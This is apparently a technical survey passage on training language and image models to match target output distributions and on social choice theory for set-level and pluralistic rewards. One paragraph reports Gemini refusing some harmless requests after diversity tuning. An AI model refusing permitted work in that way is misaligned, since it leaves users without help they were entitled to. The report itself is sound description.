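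The subtraction also weakens rewards for variety. In a group of two, each response is equally far from the other, so a bonus for pairwise distance cancels when GRPO compares them. The bonus keeps a third of its intended weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. If the bonus is added to the reward, a developer can restore its intended weight by multiplying it by 3 or 7/3, but no such correction works when the reward multiplies quality by distance, as in DARLING.

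On NoveltyBench, Gao and colleagues used a multiplied reward of this kind. The untrained 9B model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten samples. With groups of eight, GRPO reduced this to 3.51, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.55. Single responses from the GRPO model scored slightly higher for quality, at 9.07 against 8.70. DARLING's earlier gains are therefore real but probably smaller than its reward could have produced.

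### Sampling from stated distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 80 distributions from five families, including biased coins and counts of successes in repeated trials. Each prompt described a distribution and asked for one draw. The model correctly stated the type and parameters of at least 90% of the distributions in five of six families, but it could not sample from them.

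The table compares the witness advantage with supervised training, which directly teaches the model the target probability of every possible answer. The first three rows give the median excess distance, where lower is better. The first two rows exclude the Zipf family, which has a few common outcomes and many rare ones. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

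| | Untrained | Witness advantage | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distributions | 0.477 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.094 |
| Five new families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 58.3% | 48.2% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 52.8% | 28.1% |

Supervised training fitted familiar distributions better but damaged the model's other abilities. Some of that damage may have come from running it without a KL penalty and at a learning rate five times as high. The witness advantage also transferred unevenly to new families of distributions. The excess fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for one family but rose slightly, from 0.615 to 0.623, for another, which counts the empty boxes left after balls land in boxes at random.

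For the coin with a target heads probability of 0.005, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, a large improvement but still about eight times the target. The KL penalty accounts for much of the remaining error because it pulls the model back toward its original behavior. With the weight of 0.02 used in training, the best compromise between the target and the original model is a heads probability between 0.02 and 0.03. Subtracting the group average cannot explain the excess, because with groups of 64 it would push the probability of heads to zero for this target.

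The method also worked on opinion questions and on draws from an urn with stated proportions of colours, where it removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance. When the prompt did not state the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, it still removed 56% to 69%. However, the training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

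### Simpler rewards and rare answers

The obvious alternative is to score a whole group by its distance from the target and give every member that score. GRPO compares scores within a group, so identical scores would produce zero advantages. Arabi and colleagues therefore split 256 responses into four subgroups of 64 and compared the subgroups' scores. On the training distributions outside the Zipf family, this left the median distance at 0.55, the same as before training. The gap between the two methods was smaller on new families, where the group score removed 25% to 31% of the excess distance and the witness advantage removed 34% to 39%, with overlapping error margins.

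A group score of this kind can also favour leaving out rare answers. Suppose one answer has a target probability of 0.9 and 64 rare answers share the remaining 0.1. If a model samples perfectly from the target, its groups of 64 outputs are still an average distance of 0.1056 from it, because so few draws cannot reproduce it exactly. A model that always gives the common answer has a distance of 0.1, so it scores better. If the rare answers stood for small minorities, the reward would encourage the model to leave them out.

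Arabi and colleagues conclude that training needs separate credit for each answer, but the results for Poly-EPO narrow that conclusion. Poly-EPO, which also starts from scores for sets, did as well as Team-GRPO on pairs with a reward whose average is highest at the target. The choice of group score therefore matters as much as how training divides that score among the answers.

Rewarding only the direction of the error causes another problem with rare answers. Suppose each response gets +1 when its answer is too rare among the other responses and −1 when it is too common. Any answer with a target below 1/(G − 1) then counts as too common once it appears elsewhere in the group, so its reward no longer depends on the target. In groups of 64, an answer that should appear once in a thousand responses keeps a positive average advantage until it appears about eleven times in a thousand. This rule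 did about as well as the witness advantage on most families, but on Zipf distributions it ended at a median distance of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the witness advantage.

*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel et al., 2025) introduced GAPO, the closest earlier method. As Arabi and colleagues describe it, a response earns 1 minus the amount by which its answer's frequency in the group exceeds an equal share. In HHHT, each H earns 0.75 and T earns 1.25. GRPO then subtracts the average, leaving −0.125 and +0.375, which are 3/8 of the witness advantages.

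Unlike the other method, GAPO counts the response being scored when it calculates an answer's frequency. Arabi and colleagues show that this nearly doubles the push towards fewer answers. The difference disappears when the target is equal and all responses are valid, because both rewards then fall linearly as an answer becomes more common and differ only in scale after the subtraction. GAPO's main limitation is that it assumes an equal target, so it can train a model to choose digits evenly but not to answer heads 0.5% of the time.

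### Balancing pictures of people

For images, Wang and colleagues supplied the target through the training data. They used mDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator that strongly favoured certain genders and races. They used 40 occupations for training and 10 for testing. For each occupation, the chosen group had six pictures, one for each combination of two genders and three races (Black, white and Asian). The rejected group came from the original model. The probability of a picture is hard to calculate for this kind of generator, so the loss compares how well the new and original models remove noise from the pictures, averaged over each group.

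The table gives the Simpson index, averaged over occupations. It cannot exceed 0.5 for two genders or 0.667 for three races.

| | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | mDPO | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.667 |

If every occupation had the same gender split, these values would correspond to 94/6 for the original model, 80/20 after fine-tuning and 77/23 after mDPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on balanced pictures, and comparing groups added a little more. DPO did worse than fine-tuning on both measures. It used one picture from each group while mDPO used six, so some of mDPO's advantage over DPO may again come from more data.

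As with AAAB and ABBB, the index does not show which gender is rarer, and it does not measure picture quality. Separate scores for gender and race can also hide gaps in their combinations. Suppose a third of the pictures show white men, a third show Black women, and the rest are split evenly between Asian men and Asian women. Both indices are at their maximum, but there are no white women or Black men.

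Li, Singh and Grover (2024) also use preferences between whole sets of pictures in PopAlign, but they compute the practical loss on individual pictures from the two sets. They report less bias with little drop in quality. Individual pictures can be enough when the two sets differ in composition, just as single responses are enough for ordinary DPO.

The witness advantage could set the shares more directly. A classifier could label each picture in a group, and Flow-GRPO could train on the resulting advantages. But Flow-GRPO gives every step of drawing a picture the same credit. Liu and colleagues point out that early steps determine the overall structure while late steps refine details. A correction meant for the kind of person shown would therefore also change how the model draws unrelated details.

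### Choosing the target

None of these methods determines what the frequencies should be. Suppose a fifth of the software engineers in a country are women, and a group of generated images shows three men and one woman. With an equal target, each man's image gets a value of −0.33 and the woman's gets +1, after subtracting the average. With a target of 80% men, to match the country, the values are only −0.03 and +0.1, so training would barely correct the same images.

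Equal shares need no statistics and counteract the stereotype that an occupation belongs to one group, but they would be misleading in a simulated survey or a picture meant to show the profession as it is. Population shares are accurate in those cases, but they reproduce existing inequality, and the developer has to choose a country and a year. The choice of population also matters for opinions. Gao and colleagues note that a model trained on a population's answers also reproduces its disagreements, and they advise choosing that population carefully.

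The prompt often determines the target. A request for a female engineer leaves no gender balance to correct, and a historical scene may allow only a narrow range of people. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people after users received racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. He still defended variety for open prompts, such as a request for a picture of someone walking a dog.

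Using a single target for all prompts makes this kind of error more likely. Arabi and colleagues trained their model to follow whatever distribution the prompt states, which separates learning to sample from choosing the shares. An image service could then use equal shares for one request and historical shares for another without retraining the model. Someone would still have to choose the shares for prompts that do not state them.

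### Errors in the labels

The gender or race of a person in a generated picture is a judgement about appearance, unlike the unambiguous result of a coin flip. There is no real person to ask, so a label can only be checked against other viewers' impressions. The categories also limit what training can balance. With the three races that Wang and colleagues used, a classifier would have to assign a person of mixed or Indigenous heritage to one of the three or leave the picture out.

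Even when viewers agree, a classifier's unequal error rates shift the result. Suppose it labels 10% of the women as men and 2% of the men as women. If training makes the labels exactly even, the true share w of women satisfies 0.9w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.5, so w is about 55%. A developer who knows the error rates can compensate by aiming for 46% female labels. But the rates may vary between occupations, for instance if the classifier relies on clothing, and they may change during training if the model learns to produce pictures that the classifier mislabels.

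## What do social choice theorems imply for judgements about sets?

A set-level signal requires a judge who can say which of two groups is better. Rankings of single responses are easier to collect, so it would be convenient if they determined which group the judge prefers. Social choice theorists have studied when they do, and what happens when many judges disagree.

### What happens to the set

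Suppose a judge ranks response x above response y. The place of the set {x, y} depends on what happens to its members. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, distinguish three readings:

| Reading of the set | {x, y} compared with {x} | Corresponding training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance selects one member | Worse, because y might come up | Average reward of the group |
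| A person chooses one member | Equally good, or better if the person's tastes may change | Best reward in the group, pass@k |
| A person receives every member | Better if y is worth having, worse if it is not | Total value of a list |

A user who gets one sampled response to a prompt is in the first situation. A user who sees four pictures and keeps one is in the second, and a user who asks for a list of ideas may be in the third.

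### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, study the first reading, in which some device selects one member and the judge does not know the probabilities. The judge ranks the responses strictly from best to worst. The task is to rank all non-empty sets of these responses. This ranking must be transitive and complete, so that for any two sets, one is at least as good as the other. It must also meet two conditions:

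- **Dominance.** Adding a response that is better than every member improves a set. Adding a response that is worse than every member makes it worse.
- **Independence.** If set S is strictly better than set T, and response x is in neither, then S with x added is at least as good as T with x added.

Kannai and Peleg prove that no such ranking exists if there are at least six responses.

The proof begins with a lemma that every set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members. The members x₁, …, xₙ are numbered from best to worst. Dominance makes {x₁} better than {x₁, …, xₙ₋₁}, because each added member is worse than all the earlier ones. By independence, adding xₙ to both makes {x₁, xₙ} at least as good as the full set. Similarly, {x₂, …, xₙ} is better than {xₙ}, so adding x₁ to both makes the full set at least as good as {x₁, xₙ}. The two are therefore equally good.

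Now compare {x₃} with {x₂, x₅}.

1. Suppose {x₃} is strictly better. Adding x₆ to both makes {x₃, x₆} at least as good as {x₂, x₅, x₆}. By the lemma, {x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆} is then at least as good as {x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆}. But the second set is the first with a better response added, so dominance requires it to be strictly better.
2. Suppose instead that {x₂, x₅} is at least as good as {x₃}. It is then strictly better than {x₄}. Adding x₁ to both makes {x₁, x₂, x₅} at least as good as {x₁, x₄}. By the lemma, {x₁, …, x₅} is at least as good as {x₁, …, x₄}, although it is the same set with a worse response added.

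Both cases contradict dominance, and completeness allows no third case.

With five responses or fewer, suitable rankings exist. Barberà and Pattanaik showed that three responses are enough for a contradiction if independence must preserve strict preferences. Dominance makes {x₁} better than {x₁, x₂}, so adding x₃ to both makes {x₁, x₃} better than {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Dominance also makes {x₂, x₃} better than {x₃}, so adding x₁ to both makes {x₁, x₂, x₃} better than {x₁, x₃}, which contradicts the first result.

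One way to satisfy both conditions is to leave some pairs of sets unranked. Kannai and Peleg point out that both hold if S counts as at least as good as T only when its best and worst members are at least as good as T's best and worst members, respectively. This rule cannot compare {x₃} with {x₂, x₅}, so a developer who used it would have to discard such comparisons.

### What the theorem means for group rewards

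Two common ways to score a set each violate one of the conditions. Summing positive scores violates dominance, because adding a poor response still raises the total. Averaging violates independence. For example, a set with scores 10 and 5 averages 7.5, which is lower than a set with a single 8. Adding a response with score 0 to both sets changes the averages to 5 and 4, which reverses the order.

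That reversal happens only because the two sets differ in size. In GRPO or mDPO, groups have a fixed size and may contain repeats. If one group of four has a higher average than another, adding the same fifth response to both does not change their order. Dominance compares sets of different sizes, so it places no constraint on groups of the same size. The theorem therefore does not rule out average rewards for fixed-size groups. It becomes relevant when a program removes duplicates before scoring, or when a model decides how many ideas to list.

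A preference for variety causes a more basic problem, which also affects groups of a fixed size. Suppose A and A′ are jokes that use the same pun, B is a different joke, and the judge finds A slightly funnier than B. If A′ is added to each, a judge who will hear both jokes in a pair may well prefer {B, A′} to {A, A′}, because the second use of a pun adds less than the first. This reversal violates independence. Rewarding variety therefore means giving up independence, and the score of a response has to depend on what else is in the group.

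The reversal makes no sense if one person receives one joke at random, since that person never hears the pun repeated. It makes sense if the person hears both jokes or chooses between them, or if the judge is thinking of many users who each receive one response. Annotators who compare groups therefore need to know which situation to imagine. Otherwise, two annotators with the same tastes in single responses could give opposite labels.

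### Counting options and counting attributes

In the second reading, a larger choice may be valuable in itself. Barberà and colleagues describe a theorem by Pattanaik and Xu about ranking sets by the freedom of choice they offer. The theorem assumes transitivity and three other conditions: all sets with one option offer the same freedom, two options offer more than one, and adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare. The only ranking that satisfies all of these orders sets by their number of options. Under this rule, a paraphrase adds as much as a new idea. Barberà and colleagues report the objection that several similar options may not offer as much freedom as the same number of distinct ones, and they note that answering it requires a definition of dissimilarity.

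Nehring and Puppe supply one in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They start from attributes, which are features that responses may share, and give each attribute a a weight λ_a of zero or more. The diversity of a set S is the total weight of the attributes found in at least one member:

v(S) = Σ λ_a, summed over the attributes that occur in S.

An exact copy of a response already in the set adds nothing, and a near-duplicate adds only the weight of what is new in it. As the set grows, the amount a given response would add stays the same or falls.

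Counting clusters is the special case in which each response has exactly one attribute and all weights are equal. In general, a response can have several attributes, but it can belong to only one cluster. The table compares the two approaches for short stories, using fantasy, horror, the sea and the city as attributes, each with a weight of 1.

| Set of stories | Clusters by genre | Clusters by genre and setting | Attribute diversity |
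|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy at sea, twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fantasy at sea, fantasy in a city | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fantasy at sea, horror in a city | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All four combinations | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Clusters by genre don't distinguish the first two rows, and the finer clusters don't distinguish the second and third. Attribute diversity distinguishes both pairs but is the same in the last two rows. If combinations of attributes matter, each combination can be an attribute with its own weight. This would also reveal the lack of white women in the earlier example of engineers, where the pictures covered both genders and all three races.

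Like the cluster ratio, attribute diversity is the same for AAAB and AABB. Its average over sampled groups does depend on frequencies, however. If the policy gives a response with attribute a with probability π(a), the expected diversity of n independent responses is

Σ λ_a · [1 − (1 − π(a))ⁿ].

Each term is the chance that the attribute appears at least once, so it has the same form as pass@k. An even split gives the highest value when every response has one attribute, all weights are equal, and n is at least two. Unequal weights make the best split uneven. With two kinds of response and groups of four, weighting one kind twice as heavily as the other gives optimal shares of about 56% and 44%. The weights therefore imply a target distribution, even if nobody has stated one.

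The formula can also represent a person's uncertainty about what they will want. Barberà and colleagues present a theorem by Kreps in which a set's value is the average, over possible future tastes, of the value of its best member under each taste. If each taste is for one attribute, and any response with that attribute satisfies it fully, this average equals v(S), with each attribute weighted by the probability of its taste. The reward in *Vector Policy Optimization* has the same structure, but with random weightings of criteria instead of tastes.

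### Many judges: Arrow's theorem

So far there has been one judge. Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that combine the rankings of several judges into one collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list its conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
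- If every judge ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how the judges order A and B. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With at least three alternatives and a finite number of judges, the only rules that satisfy all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one particular judge's strict preferences always prevail.

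The usual response is to weaken the last condition, but there are many ways to do this, and they can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom four rank the alternatives ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, ranks C first with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority comparisons, which form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B comes first.

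### When the alternatives are sets

If the alternatives are groups of responses, some rankings of them may be impossible. For example, a judge who prefers response A to response B will presumably also prefer {A, A} to {B, B}. Arrow's first condition is then stronger than necessary, because the rule never has to handle the impossible rankings.

This restriction does not remove the problem. Some groups repeat a single response, such as {A, A}, {B, B} and {C, C}. If judges can rank single responses in any order, they can rank these groups in any order too. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to these groups, and one judge decides every comparison among them.

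The theorem does not always imply that this judge also decides how all the other groups are ranked. Suppose groups can have one or two members, and every judge prefers any pair to any single response. A rule could place all pairs above all single responses, and let the first judge rank the single responses and the second judge rank the pairs. This rule would satisfy the other conditions without a dictator over everything, but it is little better than having one.

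More agreement about single responses may not help either. Suppose four responses range in length from one line to ten pages, and each judge has a favourite length and likes responses less the further they are from it. With an odd number of judges and strict rankings, majority comparisons of single responses never form a cycle, but majority comparisons of groups still can. In the following example, each judge values a group by its average score.

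| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One paragraph | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| One page | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten pages | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Group: one line and ten pages | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Group: two paragraphs | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Group: two single pages | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Among single answers, the paragraph beats every other length by two votes to one. Among groups, the mixed group beats the two paragraphs, the two paragraphs beat the two pages, and the two pages beat the mixed group, each by two votes to one. These majorities form a cycle, so a reward model that gives each group one score cannot reproduce all three, even though each judge's preferences are additive. Maximal lotteries spread probability over the groups in such a cycle instead of choosing where to break it.

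### What Arrow's theorem does not show

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine rankings into a single ranking, so it does not cover every signal used in training. Suppose judges score groups of outputs on a scale that means the same for every judge. Averaging the scores yields a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and orders any two groups using only their scores. The theorem does not apply because averaging uses how strongly each judge prefers one group to another, which a ranking does not record.

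*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) proves a similar result for algorithms that learn from three or more sources of data. One condition requires the outcome to stay the same when the error scale of each source is shifted or stretched separately. That condition prevents the algorithm from adding errors from different sources, and the only algorithm left learns from a single source. For human judges, the corresponding question is whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's. If it does not, averaging gives more influence to people who use a wider range of scores.

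Some rewards do not combine anyone's preferences. For example, a program that counts distinct correct answers produces a complete ranking of groups without a vote, although its developer has chosen what to count. The theorem also concerns what could happen across all possible rankings. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical guarantees of this kind usually ignore how real data are distributed. If judges mostly agree, conflicts among the conditions may be rare.

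### Reward learning as a Borda count

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons are already using a voting rule. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of judges who prefer response y to response z, and let D be the distribution from which the compared responses come. The Borda score of y is

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D,

where a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie, or one half. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, present the theorem that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by this score. It assumes that the shares P are known exactly, that every response can have its own reward, and that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

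The proof is short. Training minimises

L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z both drawn from D.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward r(y) is zero:

D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0.

Dividing by D(y), the probability of y, and rearranging gives

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Zermelo used the underlying identity in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

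The proof does not require the Bradley–Terry model to describe people correctly. Even if the judges disagree in ways that no single set of scores can reproduce, the fitted rewards follow the Borda order. In the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, responses with higher Borda scores also have their probabilities multiplied by a larger factor.

Borda scores favour responses that do reasonably well against all the others. Suppose 45% of judges rank A first, M second and B last, 45% rank them in the reverse order, and 10% rank M first, then A, then B. M's Borda score against the other two responses is 0.55, while A's is 0.5 and B's is 0.45, so M earns the highest reward although only 10% of judges like it best. The group {A, B} would contain the favourite of 90% of the judges, and committee rules take such facts into account.

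The theorem also applies when the alternatives are groups, provided each group can have its own reward. A group's reward then depends on how often judges prefer it to the other groups in the comparison data, so it also depends on which groups the data contain.

### How near-duplicates change the winner

Borda scores avoid dictatorship by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 60% of judges rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A, where C is a slightly worse copy of B. The table shows the average share of judges who prefer each response to the others.

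| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| With C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so 60% still prefer A. But everyone prefers B to its worse copy, which raises B's average to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7.

Adding C can have a large effect on the trained policy. Without C, A's fitted reward is 0.41 higher than B's. With C, B's is 0.31 higher than A's if all pairs are equally common in the data. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, adding C changes the exact optimum at β = 0.1 from a policy where A is 58 times as likely as B to one where B is 21 times as likely as A.

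The reversal depends on how consistently judges prefer B to the copy, C. If they cannot tell the two apart and split evenly, B's score rises only to 0.45, and A stays ahead. With one copy, B overtakes A when more than 80% of judges prefer B to C. With m equally good copies, the threshold is 60% plus 20%/m, so a weaker preference for B can reverse the order when there are more copies.

This matters here because groups sampled from one policy tend to contain near-duplicates. The chat models in NoveltyBench often gave only two or three distinct answers in ten samples. If annotators compare responses from such groups, the best version of the common answer easily wins many comparisons against its variants. Training then raises its probability, and the next round of samples may contain still more variants. Comparing whole groups does not avoid this problem. If a policy gives one answer 90% of the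 time, about 66% of its groups of four contain nothing else, so most groups in the data are near-duplicates of one another.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. This ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A would win with or without C, because it beats both B and C. Copies can still affect the ranking when majorities form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. Adding a slightly worse copy of A gives A and C two wins each, while B still has one.

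### A weighted remedy

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to crowded responses. Their requirement, as Halpern and colleagues state it, is that when a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and no existing reward should change by more than a small amount.

To achieve this, they represent responses as points in a bounded space and calculate a weight w(y) for each response, the share of the space that is closer to y than to any other response in the data. Ten paraphrases of one answer have to divide their region among themselves. The loss multiplies each comparison of y and z by w(y) · w(z) and adds a penalty on large rewards:

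−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)².

The positive constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method meets the requirement if P changes smoothly as the responses change.

That last condition matters in the example. Suppose A has a weight of 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, A's weighted Borda score is 1/2 · 0.5 + 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.55. B's score is 1/2 · 0.4 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0.5 = 0.575, so B still wins. The proof does not cover this case because smoothness requires judges to split almost evenly between two almost identical responses, and here everyone prefers B to C. If only 85% preferred B to C, the weights would change the winner from B to A.

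The method also leaves part of the problem to whoever chooses the embedding and distance that determine which responses count as close. With pictures, differences in background could again count as variety.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

When each response has its own unconstrained reward, Bradley–Terry training respects unanimous preferences. If every judge has a consistent ranking and prefers y⁺ to y⁻, then y⁺ does at least as well against every other response, so it has the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail for real reward models, which share parameters across responses so that they can score responses outside the training data.

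Ge and colleagues studied reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that for each loss in a broad family of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, there are features, responses and judges for which every judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ but the fitted model ranks y⁻ higher. Hollender and Kraiczy extended this result to richer classes of reward model.

A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose the reward is a weight times warmth plus another weight times detail. Of the judges, 40% value responses at 3 · warmth − detail, and 60% at 3 · detail − warmth. The data contain equal numbers of three comparisons:

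- Two responses differ by 1 unit of warmth, and 40% prefer the warmer one.
- Two responses differ by 10 units of detail, and 60% prefer the more detailed one.
- Response y⁺ has 0.1 units more of both than y⁻, and everyone prefers y⁺.

The best fit gives warmth a weight of about −0.20 and detail a weight of about +0.04, so the reward of y⁺ is 0.016 lower than that of y⁻. Both disagreements are split 60 to 40, but the one about detail is spread over ten units, so its weight per unit is much smaller. The unanimous comparison halves the weight of warmth, which would otherwise be about −0.41, but the differences in that comparison are too small to reverse the order. The model could have ranked y⁺ higher, since it would do so with the weights of either group of judges.

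Additive group rewards face a stricter limit. In the random-digit example, mDPO cannot learn to rank {3, 5} above both {3, 3} and {5, 5}, even with unlimited data and judges who all agree. A reward model that learns a separate score for each group would learn this ranking.

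## Which objectives make a group serve people who disagree?

A group of responses can serve people when no single response would please them all. Suppose a disputed question has three possible answers: a firm yes (A1), a qualified yes (A2), and a no (B). Of the people asked, 60% rank them A1, A2, B, and 40% rank them B, A2, A1.

If each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, then per hundred people A1 gets 120 points, A2 gets 100 and B gets 80. These totals are Borda scores, and a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons ranks the answers in the same order. A developer who picks the two answers with the highest rewards therefore gets A1 and A2, and leaves out B, the favourite of two people in five.

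### Counting each person's best answer

The Chamberlin–Courant rule, a voting rule for choosing committees, scores a set by adding up how much each person likes their favorite member of it. It chooses the set with the highest total.

| Set | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Chamberlin–Courant total | Sum of separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2} | 120 | 40 | 160 | 220 |
| {A1, B} | 120 | 80 | 200 | 200 |
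| {A2, B} | 60 | 80 | 140 | 180 |

The rule chooses {A1, B}, which gives everyone their favourite. The rule's score is not additive, because B adds 80 points to a set containing only A1 but 40 to a set containing only A2. The rule suits a user who sees several answers and keeps one. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could also list the answers chosen by such a rule as bullet points in one response.

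Ordinary comparison data may not be enough to find the best set. In a second population, 20% rank the answers A1 > A2 > B, 40% rank them A1 > B > A2, and 40% rank them A2 > B > A1. In both populations, 60% prefer A1 to A2, 60% prefer A1 to B, and 60% prefer A2 to B. But in the second population {A1, A2} scores 200 and {A1, B} scores 160, the reverse of the first. If a dataset does not record who made each comparison, the two populations look the same.

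Comparisons of whole sets do distinguish the two populations. If people choose between {A1, A2} and {A1, B}, knowing that they will keep one answer from the set they choose, the 60% who like A1 best are indifferent in both populations. The other 40% choose {A1, B} in the first population and {A1, A2} in the second. Preferences between sets can therefore contain information that pooled comparisons of single responses lack.

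### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A different approach chooses probabilities for the answers instead of a fixed set. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery is a policy π for which

Σ π(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every answer z, summed over all answers y.

No single answer beats the policy on average, so no mixture of answers does either. The policy is also the solution of a game in which two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer is more popular wins the margin between the two answers.

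Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to play this game. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of E[P(y ≻ z)], with y drawn from π and z from π′.

This avoids giving each response a single score, which cannot represent a cycle of preferences. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. They also cite a theorem by Brandl and Brandt that, in a setting with probabilities, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets the key conditions of Arrow's theorem. Extra copies of one answer can change the Borda scores of the others, but not their probabilities in a maximal lottery.

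Maximal lotteries produce variety when majorities form a cycle. If three equal groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The maximal lottery then gives each answer a probability of one third.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons of red, green and blue. When preferences were cyclic, the model trained with a Nash-learning method named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with ordinary RLHF named only green. In another test, 40% of people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and 60% ranked them blue, red, green. The RLHF model almost always named red, the Borda winner. The Nash-learning model almost always named blue, because 60% preferred it to each of the other colours.

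As the last result shows, maximal lotteries do not always produce variety. If 51% prefer one of two answers, that answer gets all the probability. In the opening example, A1 beats both other answers, so the policy always gives A1. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has optimal welfare guarantees, but these do not ensure any particular outcome for the 40%.

Even in a cycle, the probabilities need not be proportional to how many voters rank each answer first. In Conitzer and colleagues' election with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Yet 8 voters rank A first, 9 rank B first and 6 rank C first.

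The KL term in ordinary RLHF does not ensure proportionality either. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to the three answers in the opening example, and all pairs are equally common in the comparison data. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum gives A1 about 93%, A2 about 6% and B about 0.4%. B is the first choice of 40% of people but gets less probability than A2, which is nobody's first choice.

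### Probability in proportion to support

The simplest proportional lottery, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. In the opening example it gives A1 60% of the time and B 40%. In the second population it gives A1 60% of the time and A2 40%, so a developer cannot compute it from pooled pairwise comparisons.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove this limit in general and propose an approximation. For each answer y, let u(y) be the smallest share of people who prefer it in any of its comparisons. People who rank y first prefer it in all of them, so their share cannot exceed u(y). The method uses these ceilings to set the policy:

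π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers).

The ceilings in the example are 0.6 for A1 and 0.4 for both A2 and B, so the policy gives A1 a probability of 3/7 and the other two 2/7 each. A2 and B get the same probability because either could be the favourite of 40% of people, as the two populations show. When B's share is 40%, it gets 29%, which is 71% of that share. With M answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its share in every population, which is a fifth when there are ten answers.

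If a policy always chooses an answer that beats every rival, it cannot be proportional, because it gives no probability to the answers that everyone else prefers. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from near-proportional shares towards a single winner.

They first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability of being recommended by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest result. This was 0.49 with their method and zero with both RLHF and Nash learning. But people preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one only 60% of the time with their method, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning.

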